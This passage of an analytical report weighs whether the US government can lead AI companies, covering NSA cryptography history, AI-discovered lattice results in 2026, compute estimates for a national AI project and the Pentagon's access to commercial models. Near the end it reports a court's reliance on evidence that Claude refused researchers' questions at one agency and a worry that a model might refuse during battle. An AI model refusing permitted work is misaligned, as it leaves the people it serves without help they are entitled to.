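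The US government also tried to keep T long. In 1978 it imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after protests. From the early 1980s the NSA asked academics to submit papers for voluntary review before publication. Export rules restricted the sale of strong encryption abroad until the end of the 1990s.

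These efforts failed to stop the field from growing. Banks needed encryption, and later online sellers did too. Cryptographers founded an international association in 1982 and held regular conferences. In 1997 the US government invited proposals from around the world for a successor to DES. It chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2003 the NSA approved that cipher for top secret information. The NSA might have approved it even if its own private knowledge was decades ahead, provided it had checked the cipher and found nothing wrong, but it no longer needed to design the cipher itself.

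Growth in the outside research community shortens a secret lead in two ways. Suppose the number of outside researchers increases tenfold while the classified team stays the same size, and assume that the rates of discovery and rediscovery are proportional to the number of people looking. Then s falls from 1 to 0.1 and T from 15 years to 1.5, so the lead falls from 15 years to about eight weeks. Real research isn't so regular, and new researchers are rarely as productive as the first ones. But this shows how the NSA could have had a lead of many years in 1975 and lost it within a generation without getting any worse at its work.

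The commenter who put the NSA's lead at 20 to 30 years also claimed that the agency had steered outsiders towards elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key encryption, knowing it was flawed. That claim has weakened recently, though some suspicion was reasonable. In 2006 the US government standardised a random number generator that was based on elliptic curves and promoted by the NSA. By August 2007, two Microsoft researchers had shown how the generator's designer could have built in a secret way to predict its output. The government stopped recommending the generator after documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, reinforced the suspicion.

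The more widely used curves have long raised a similar suspicion, because the NSA supplied the numbers behind them without explaining where they came from. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an internal Anthropic model worked out in under half an hour how the agency had generated most of them. Someone had used an ordinary random number function from the C programming language and started it from the computer's clock. The ten start times that the model recovered fall between May 1997 and April 1998. Anthropic argues that such a simple procedure leaves less room for someone to have deliberately chosen weak numbers. The finding does not prove that the curves are secure.

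Unlike cryptography, AI developed in the open, at universities and companies, and no agency ever employed most of its specialists. The secrets are different too. Cocks's method took up a few pages, and a handful of people in one office could keep it secret. Some AI discoveries, such as a better training method, could be kept the same way, though they may not stay secret for long for other reasons. But a classified team that wanted a better general-purpose model would also have to train one. To gain a large lead like the one the NSA once had, the team would need secrets that last for years and a share of the world's AI research that no government is publicly known to have.

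### The discoveries of late 2026

At the end of 2026 the NSA itself announced that private companies had found something important in its own speciality.

The story began on 30 November, when Anthropic publicly released four papers on lattice cryptography. This method protects data with geometric problems that mathematicians think even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. Quantum computers are still under development, but they could break much of the public-key encryption now in use. The US government adopted two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in 2024, partly because of this threat.

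ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the company's post, which describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind those standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is far slower than existing methods. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the "structured" lattices on which both standards rely, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Unreleased Claude models had found the results, and the company had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government.

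The outsiders agreed that nothing in use was in danger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, estimated that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's encryption this way would have at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). In iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, called the finding "a big theoretical result" but said that a real threat would require many more surprising breakthroughs.

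Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA issued a different and vaguer warning. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. It urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. In a joint statement the same day with the White House's cyber director and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, the NSA said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

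Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to its article in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). They may be compatible. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they cannot yet read and store it in the hope of decoding it later. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year is therefore still serious for military information that must stay secret for 20 years.

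The agencies did not identify the systems, the companies or the effect. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve for its most sensitive networks. It did not state that anyone had broken these methods, and it left the lattice standards unchanged. It even suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. These steps do not look like the response to a general collapse of encryption.

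The warning was probably not about Anthropic's papers. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery (republished in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The Financial Times attributed the warning to unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had been briefed and wrote in a post, "Yes, it's a big deal" (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

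Faisal also relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed the request. onvista's *NSA schlägt Alarm* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI had already told its researchers not to use AI on mathematics that could break encryption, so the company may have needed little persuading.

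### Who leads in codebreaking now

The simplest reading is that the companies made the discoveries before the NSA did. After they told the NSA, it issued an urgent warning and, if the reports are right, tried to restrict their research. A codebreaking agency 20 years ahead of everyone would have had less reason to be alarmed. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as quoted in Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His centre is part of GCHQ, so he would have been well placed to hear if anyone in Britain had already known.

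But the NSA may have known too. An agency that had discovered the same weakness years ago would also want to stop others from publishing it, and would hurry to protect its own networks once it learned that outsiders could find it. It could do both without admitting that it already knew. GCHQ stayed silent for 20 years after outsiders rediscovered public-key encryption, so silence and an official's use of the word "new" are both weak evidence that the NSA didn't know. The NSA has also spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and has kept the results secret, according to the New York Times report as summarised by Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*.

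The agency's earlier conduct provides a little evidence against this. When it knew of weaknesses in DES-like ciphers and in SHA, it had the American standards strengthened without explaining why. If it had long known about the new weakness, it would probably have quietly moved its own users to something safer. It had been urging them towards quantum-resistant encryption for years, but the threat from quantum computers is enough to explain that. In an undated statement on those newer methods, the NSA said it had reviewed the proposals and was confident in the lattice-based schemes built on well-studied problems. This may be its honest judgement, but an agency with a secret would say the same.

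Outsiders can't choose between these explanations with much confidence without knowing what the companies found. Either way, the NSA's lead over the companies has shrunk. If the agency didn't already know the result, the companies were ahead of it on this point, and if it did, its lead on this point has just ended because at least one company now has the same result.

The NSA is ahead of the public research community because it knows what the discoveries are, while academics and ordinary users still do not. But its lead may come entirely from what the companies told it. If the two companies did agree to work only through small teams in contact with the agency, the discoveries might also stay secret for longer.

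## The view that a state could win by scale

No government dominates AI research as the NSA once dominated cryptography, but some people think the United States could buy that position. A state team with far more chips and money than anyone else might pull ahead of the cluster that Léveillé described.

The best-known prediction of such a team is in "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every mental task. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't think this had to mean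 nationalisation, and compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Scale is only part of Aschenbrenner's case. He wanted Western countries to pool their best scientists and every AI chip they could find, but he also argued that private companies cannot keep Chinese spies out and that no chief executive should command such powerful AI. In a footnote, he expected open-source models to trail by a couple of years as AGI approached, about six times the four-month lag Epoch AI measures now.

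In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. The commission asked for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders before those of other customers. The commissioners approved their report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024). *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project style AI* notes that they gave no specific investment strategy.

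*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) set out a more detailed plan. Harris and Harris had interviewed more than 100 specialists in AI, intelligence, energy and law. Most of the energy, defence and security experts they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The government would also struggle to pay for it. Cloud companies were about to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 per cent of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year. Harris and Harris therefore proposed a partnership with the companies, probably under the Department of Energy, in which investors would earn a return from selling some of the resulting models.

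### Epoch AI's estimate

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how much further ahead a national project would get. Berg and Ho (2025) made the most careful attempt at one in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025. They assume that the US government starts the project, the project pools the private sector's AI resources, and spending reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan or Apollo programmes. They leave open how secret the project would be and do not predict that it will happen.

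The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP at its peak, which would now be about $122 billion a year. NASA received about 0.8 per cent at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the higher figure to work out the largest training run the project could afford:

- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware.
- In the first year, each dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, based on the price of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. This improves by 30 per cent a year, so the three years' purchases equal 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or 3.99 times the first year's.
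- All the chips work on one model for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.
- They calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed.

Multiplied together, that gives

0.8 × 3.99 × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Their second method starts with the AI hardware already in the United States, which they value at about $99 billion, and adds projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together these would amount to about 27 million H100 equivalents, which they say could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. That looks a little high, because under the first method's speed assumptions, 27 million H100s would perform slightly under 2 × 10²⁹.

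Berg and Ho estimate that a state could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the compute of Grok 3, the largest training run when they wrote, and about 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average of 5.7, and think the government could secure it. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put the project's orders ahead of others.

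But 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million of the chips would need about 34 gigawatts. Much of the difference comes from Berg and Ho's assumption that newer chips will be more efficient, by 40 per cent a year. They also list the 40 per cent utilisation among their power assumptions. If they reduced the power in proportion to utilisation, their estimate is too low, because a chip running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed still draws most of its full power. The requirement could then be nearer 15 gigawatts, far more than those gas plants could supply.

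### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho conclude that the project would put compute about two years ahead of schedule. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would arrive in the summer of 2029, a little under two years after the project's deadline.

The project gets ahead mostly by pooling everyone's chips, with little of its advantage coming from government money. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year is about what Nvidia's American customers were on course to spend anyway. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about one year of growth.

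At the end of 2027, the project's training run would be about nine times as large as the trend predicts. If pooling chips accounts for a factor of four to five, the remaining factor of about two must come from devoting a larger share of the chips to a single model than companies do. In the calculation, every pooled chip trains that model for 100 days, which leaves none to serve customers or run other experiments. A government might accept that in a war, but in peacetime doing so would cut off a service that many businesses now depend on.

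A two-year lead in compute would also give less than a two-year lead in capability, because better methods and data drive progress too. Suppose half of the yearly gain of 14 points on Epoch's index comes from the fourfold growth in compute. A run nine times larger than the trend would then score about 11 points higher, putting it nine or ten months ahead of what separate companies would have had. If compute accounted for the whole gain, the lead would be about 19 months. The share could also be below half, since Grok 4 and Alibaba's model differed a hundredfold in compute but by less than two months in capability. A lead of a year is therefore possible on Epoch's figures but far from assured.

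Berg and Ho give several reasons why even the compute might not arrive on time. The most likely trigger for a national project is a crisis, perhaps a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Such a war might leave Nvidia unable to deliver. Buying on this scale would also drive up prices. Developers normally test a new design in a series of increasingly large runs before attempting the full one, and money does little to shorten that sequence. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much smaller jump, took longer and needed far more human effort than the company expected.

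### The companies have outgrown the Apollo programme

When Berg and Ho wrote, an Apollo-sized budget roughly matched the trend in private spending, which has since gone well past it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) adds up four companies' own spending forecasts as of the end of October 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total of $720–740 billion for the year is three times the Apollo-share figure and six times the Manhattan one, or about 2.4 per cent of GDP on the basis Berg and Ho used.

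Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. But most of the four companies' third-quarter spending went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Even if only a third of the year's total is for AI, the companies' combined AI spending is still on the scale of the Apollo programme.

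Other companies may be running a second one. The German stock-market article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists plans of $92.5 billion for Oracle, $85.6 billion for SpaceX, $38 billion for the cloud company CoreWeave and $27 billion for its competitor Nebius. These total about $243 billion, although Oracle's figure covers a year that ends in May 2027.

| Yearly spending | Billion dollars | Multiple of Apollo's share |
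|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | 122 | 0.5 |
| Apollo-era NASA's peak share of GDP | 244 | 1 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, plans for 2026 | 720–740 | 3 |
| SpaceX's Colossus data centres, plan for 2027 | 278 | 1.1 |
| Largest cloud companies, Bank of America's estimate for 2027 | up to 1,163 | 4.8 |
| Five largest cloud companies, Nvidia's forecast for 2027 | about 1,300 | 5.3 |

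The estimates for 2027 are less certain. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports Bank of America's estimate, and *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports Nvidia's. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Finance.ua reports the SpaceX plan. If SpaceX carries it out, the company will spend more on one group of data centres than NASA would spend today at its Apollo-era share of the economy.

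Private funding could also run out. Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Investors reacted by taking almost $900 billion off the value of the big technology companies. A government doesn't have to show a profit, so it could keep building after investors gave up. A state would have a better chance of winning by scale in a slump than in the boom of 2026.

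### When extra money helps

Extra money gets results only if there is something useful to spend it on. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) use the term "surface area" for how easily researchers can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. In their example, the US government would probably not have had an atomic bomb by 1935 even if it had devoted 40 per cent of GDP to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, because nobody knew what to build. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem down into tasks such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. The remaining work was mostly engineering, which a crash programme could speed up.

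Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway", and a government can misjudge it. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what we would now call AGI. Levin and Maas think the initiative started long before the field was ready.

They suggest several signs that a field has reached the runway: researchers can list the sub-problems and work on them in parallel, experiments give quick results, and the relationship between inputs and outputs is known. AI now shows some of these signs. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's error on its training task will fall as they add compute. But they can't predict which new abilities will follow, or list the steps that remain before AGI.

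Another sign is how informed people behave. In 2020 no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that the runway was still some way off. By the same test, companies that spend hundreds of billions must think money buys progress. Their spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the new chips will serve customers, and a company can expect to profit from today's AI without knowing how to build AGI.

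If AI has reached the point where far more resources would speed its development, companies can take advantage of that too. Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which would put it beyond the private sector's means. This was easy to imagine in 2020, when training GPT-3, the largest language model of the day, cost an estimated $12 million in compute. They estimated that a national project could spend about $80 billion a year. A project with ten times Amazon's planned spending for 2026 would need $2.2 trillion, or about 7 per cent of US GDP. The United States spent a much larger share on the Second World War, but no research programme has come close to 7 per cent.

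Companies spent almost nothing on nuclear weapons before the Manhattan Project, so any serious government effort was bound to be much larger than theirs. In AI, by contrast, a government that wants to lead by scale has to outspend some of the richest companies in the world.

### What the US government has now

The government's AI spending is far below that. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones. An earlier federal commission recommended spending $32 billion a year on basic AI research by 2026, according to FedScoop. Even if Congress had approved the full amount, it would be less than a twentieth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

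Secret budgets are unlikely to close the gap. The government publishes the total budget for all its intelligence agencies, which was just over $100 billion for fiscal 2024 and had to cover satellites, staff and everything else. Even if the agencies had spent all of it on AI, they would have spent a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did.

The Energy Department has some of the world's fastest scientific computers, but they are small by the standards of AI companies. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI work. Berg and Ho's pooled project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, about 600 times as many. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. These equal perhaps 250,000 H100s, about 1 per cent of the pooled project's total.

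The Genesis Mission is less of a national project than it sounds. President Trump created it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Energy Department to link its laboratories' computers and data so that researchers can train models for particular sciences and use AI to plan and run experiments. A sponsored ChinaTalk interview likewise describes one contractor's part in the programme as a "backbone for scientific research". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to work with the mission. It trains specialised scientific models and has not publicly produced a frontier model.

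The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and doesn't train AI models. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not function as a research laboratory. The "Super Intelligence" in its name means ordinary AI, because five days earlier Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains. The force's report, due around the start of February 2027, could recommend a national project, but nothing in its published aims suggests that it will.

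### A separate project or a takeover

An Apollo-sized project would still have spent slightly more than any single company in 2026. It would also have no customers, so it could use all its chips for research and training, while Amazon rents much of its capacity to others. It might well have more compute for research than OpenAI or Anthropic. This is the strongest argument for a separate state team, although it gets weaker if the plans for 2027 go ahead.

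The state would have difficulty getting enough chips. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, a budget of $244 billion would include about $195 billion a year for hardware. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* reports that Nvidia sold $107.6 billion worth of data-centre equipment worldwide in its third quarter, or about $430 billion at an annual rate. The state team's hardware budget would equal almost half of that. Nvidia cannot expand production that much at short notice, because it depends on other manufacturers. The government would therefore have to put its orders ahead of the companies' orders, which a DX rating would allow it to do.

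A state team could outspend one company but not all of them together. To get far ahead, it would have to take chips from them, either openly by merging the companies or quietly by claiming their new deliveries. Harris and Harris found that everyone they consulted thought such a project could not hide its power use from rivals. They also doubted that Congress would approve enough money for one until AI had proved as alarming as a weapon of mass destruction.

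In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a joint project with US allies and the companies as partners. He expected a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to be possible by 2030 even without a crash programme, but thought almost no company could afford it. At least four companies now spend more than $100 billion a year each, so cost is no longer a strong reason to involve governments. He also argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate, and those arguments do not depend on cost.

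A takeover would also move the companies' researchers, chips and unreleased models from the public community to the state project, which would then start at the frontier without having made the discoveries itself. If the project stopped selling the companies' models, the public research community would consist mainly of universities and open-weight developers, many of them Chinese.

The state's lead over that smaller public could grow even if the project progressed no faster than the companies had. Suppose the merger had happened in July 2026, when Kimi K3 was about five points, or four to five months, behind Claude Fable 5. If losing the American companies cut the public's pace from 14 points a year to 7, the public would need about nine months to close the same five-point gap. If the project kept gaining 14 points a year, it would be a full year ahead about three months later. The state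 would have become "substantially ahead" mostly because the American companies no longer counted as part of the public.

This wouldn't contradict Léveillé's hypothesis. It would mean that a government can get round it by ending the competition inside its own borders.

Competition from abroad would continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) advises against a US national project and lists keeping a lead over other countries first among the project's difficulties. Harris and Harris think China's government is better placed than America's to concentrate hardware and industry behind one project. They cite a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI, worth about $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China. But that money is five years of financing from a state-owned bank, or about $55 billion a year, less than half of what Meta alone plans to spend in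 2026. China's companies also have fewer advanced chips to pool, because US export controls restrict what they can buy. A Chinese national project could pull well ahead of other Chinese developers and still have less compute than the American companies.

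## The view that the state trails the companies and can lead only by early access

The US government has no frontier AI laboratory that outsiders know of, so it buys its best AI from companies. People who hold this view therefore expect a classified team to stay behind those companies. They think it could get ahead of the public only through an access lead, which means using a company's model before customers can. "The public" here means people who can only download or buy a model, not the companies that make them.

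### Why a government team would fall behind

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. A US civil servant on the standard pay scale can earn at most a little under $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and the New York Times reported that Meta's package for one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, was worth about $250 million. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the whole military to use special hiring and pay authorities for AI specialists, but he gave no figures (Department of War, 2026). Such authorities usually add only tens of thousands of dollars to a salary.

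The NSA hired excellent mathematicians on government pay for decades, but it was mostly competing with universities for them. A government can also pay more than its own salary scale allows by using contractors, which already run the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

Security clearances rule out many of the people a team would want. With few exceptions, only US citizens can get them. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, examined where researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates have since become American citizens, but close relatives in China can still count against an applicant.

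Those who do qualify have to wait for a first top secret clearance, which took about eight months on average in 2024 and 2025. The best public model gains 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or about ten points during that wait.

Buying equipment can take even longer. In September 2017 the Pentagon set out to buy a single large cloud service, the kind of system AI models run on. Companies could already buy such a service with a credit card. The Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft in October 2019, cancelled it in July 2021 after a legal fight with Amazon, and signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than five years after it started.

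A president could remove most of these obstacles for one small team. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor for the US government in 1942. The obstacles are a good reason to expect an ordinary government team to be mediocre, but a weaker reason to think an exceptional one is impossible.

### Commercial models on classified networks

Most government users of AI want to use a commercial model on the network where they work, rather than build one themselves. This is difficult on a top-secret network, which has no connection to the internet. The supplier has to install the model on computers inside the network, and officials have to approve it.

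GPT-4 is the usual example of how slow this was. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft needed 18 months to put the model on its top-secret government cloud. Part of that work may have come before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, since Bloomberg reported the service running in May 2024, about 14 months after the release.

Anthropic's Claude reached classified government networks sooner. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that Anthropic dates its first deployment there to June 2024. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts Claude's clearance for the Pentagon's own classified systems in late 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gone on sale that June, so the military was probably several months behind ordinary customers. Claude mainly summarized large amounts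 of unsorted information on those systems, and it had no connection to weapons.

For more than a year, Claude had little competition on the military's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was still the only model on those systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified ones.

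The Pentagon then opened its classified networks to other companies. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would arrive, and some companies were still settling the details.

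Newer suppliers say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or more, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). Users may wait longer than that after a model's public release, because the suppliers were describing the approval process and have an interest in good relations with their customer.

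The slow rollout of commercial models for unclassified work suggests caution about the state's ability to lead by early access. The Pentagon opened a chatbot portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other companies' models would soon follow. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a new date for ChatGPT. It arrived with Grok on 31 August, almost nine months after the portal opened (DefenseScoop, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), in a version meant largely for unclassified paperwork.

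Hegseth's memo sets a much stricter target. He complained of models that are "months or years old" and ordered a system for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. Even if the Pentagon always meets that target, its ordinary users will be up to a month behind anyone with a subscription.

### What became of government-built models

Government teams have built AI tools, but mostly around models made by others. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024, and the Air Force retired it around the end of 2025, about when GenAI.mil opened. The Army developed a similar chatbot called CamoGPT. Neither service is known to have trained a frontier model for its chatbot. Even Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, agreed with OpenAI in January 2025 to install one of the company's reasoning models on a supercomputer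 called Venado.

Hegseth's strategy also assumes that companies will lead. He wrote that the military would make use of the hundreds of billions of dollars in private AI investment, and he credited America's commercial success to competition among small teams. But he referred to "special initiatives" in classified annexes, and one of those could be a research team without outsiders knowing.

The government is short of people even to test AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Ten million dollars would cover the average 2025 stock award for fewer than seven OpenAI employees.

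The centre has also lost its leaders. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder to judge how much the government learns from its access to company models. Still, the problems of a small testing centre are poor evidence about what a separate intelligence programme could do.

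One case seems to contradict this view. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, had used generative AI for US intelligence in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The operation, called Sable Spear, looked for people and companies in China's illegal fentanyl trade. Compared with analysts working without AI, it found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people.

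This shows that an intelligence agency was an early user of AI, but not that anyone had secret AI that was better than the public's. The comparison was with human analysts, not the best public software. Rhombus was a private company that worked on unclassified data and could sell its methods elsewhere. The label "generative AI" is also broad. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019, so generating text by computer was not a secret that year.

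### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that depends on suppliers can lose access in a dispute with them. During contract negotiations, Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's January memo had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all AI contracts within 180 days.

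The US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, made matters worse. The military had used Claude in the raid, and the Pentagon claims that an Anthropic executive later raised concerns, which the company denies. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar its contractors, too, from using a product.

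Pentagon employees and contractors had six months to remove Claude. They told Reuters that they were reluctant to give it up because they thought it was better than the alternatives.

Meanwhile the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. Breaking Defense mentioned this at the beginning of May, more than five weeks before Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Mythos a "separate national security moment" but insisted that Anthropic was still a risk.

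If the report is right, the NSA probably had nothing of its own that could replace Mythos. However, an agency that protects government networks has good reason to test any tool that attackers may soon have, even if it already has a better one.

The courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable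 to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals and has challenged the ruling.

Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court on 20 October to reconsider. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of the harm the exclusion could do, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

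A military that gives up Claude may lose little general capability if it has OpenAI's latest model on its classified networks, because OpenAI's best model was less than a month behind Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in September. The loss would have been much greater in February, when Claude was the only model on those networks. It could still be large in cybersecurity if no other supplier has a model like Mythos.

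### China's military

China's military also appears to adapt other people's models. In November 2024 Reuters described papers by Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, about a tool called ChatBIT. The researchers had further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Their version had 13 billion parameters, which was small even then. So a military research team was working with an American model that was about a year old and had never been at the frontier.

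By 2025 Chinese models had become good enough to replace American ones. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can download those models, so using them gives the military no lead.

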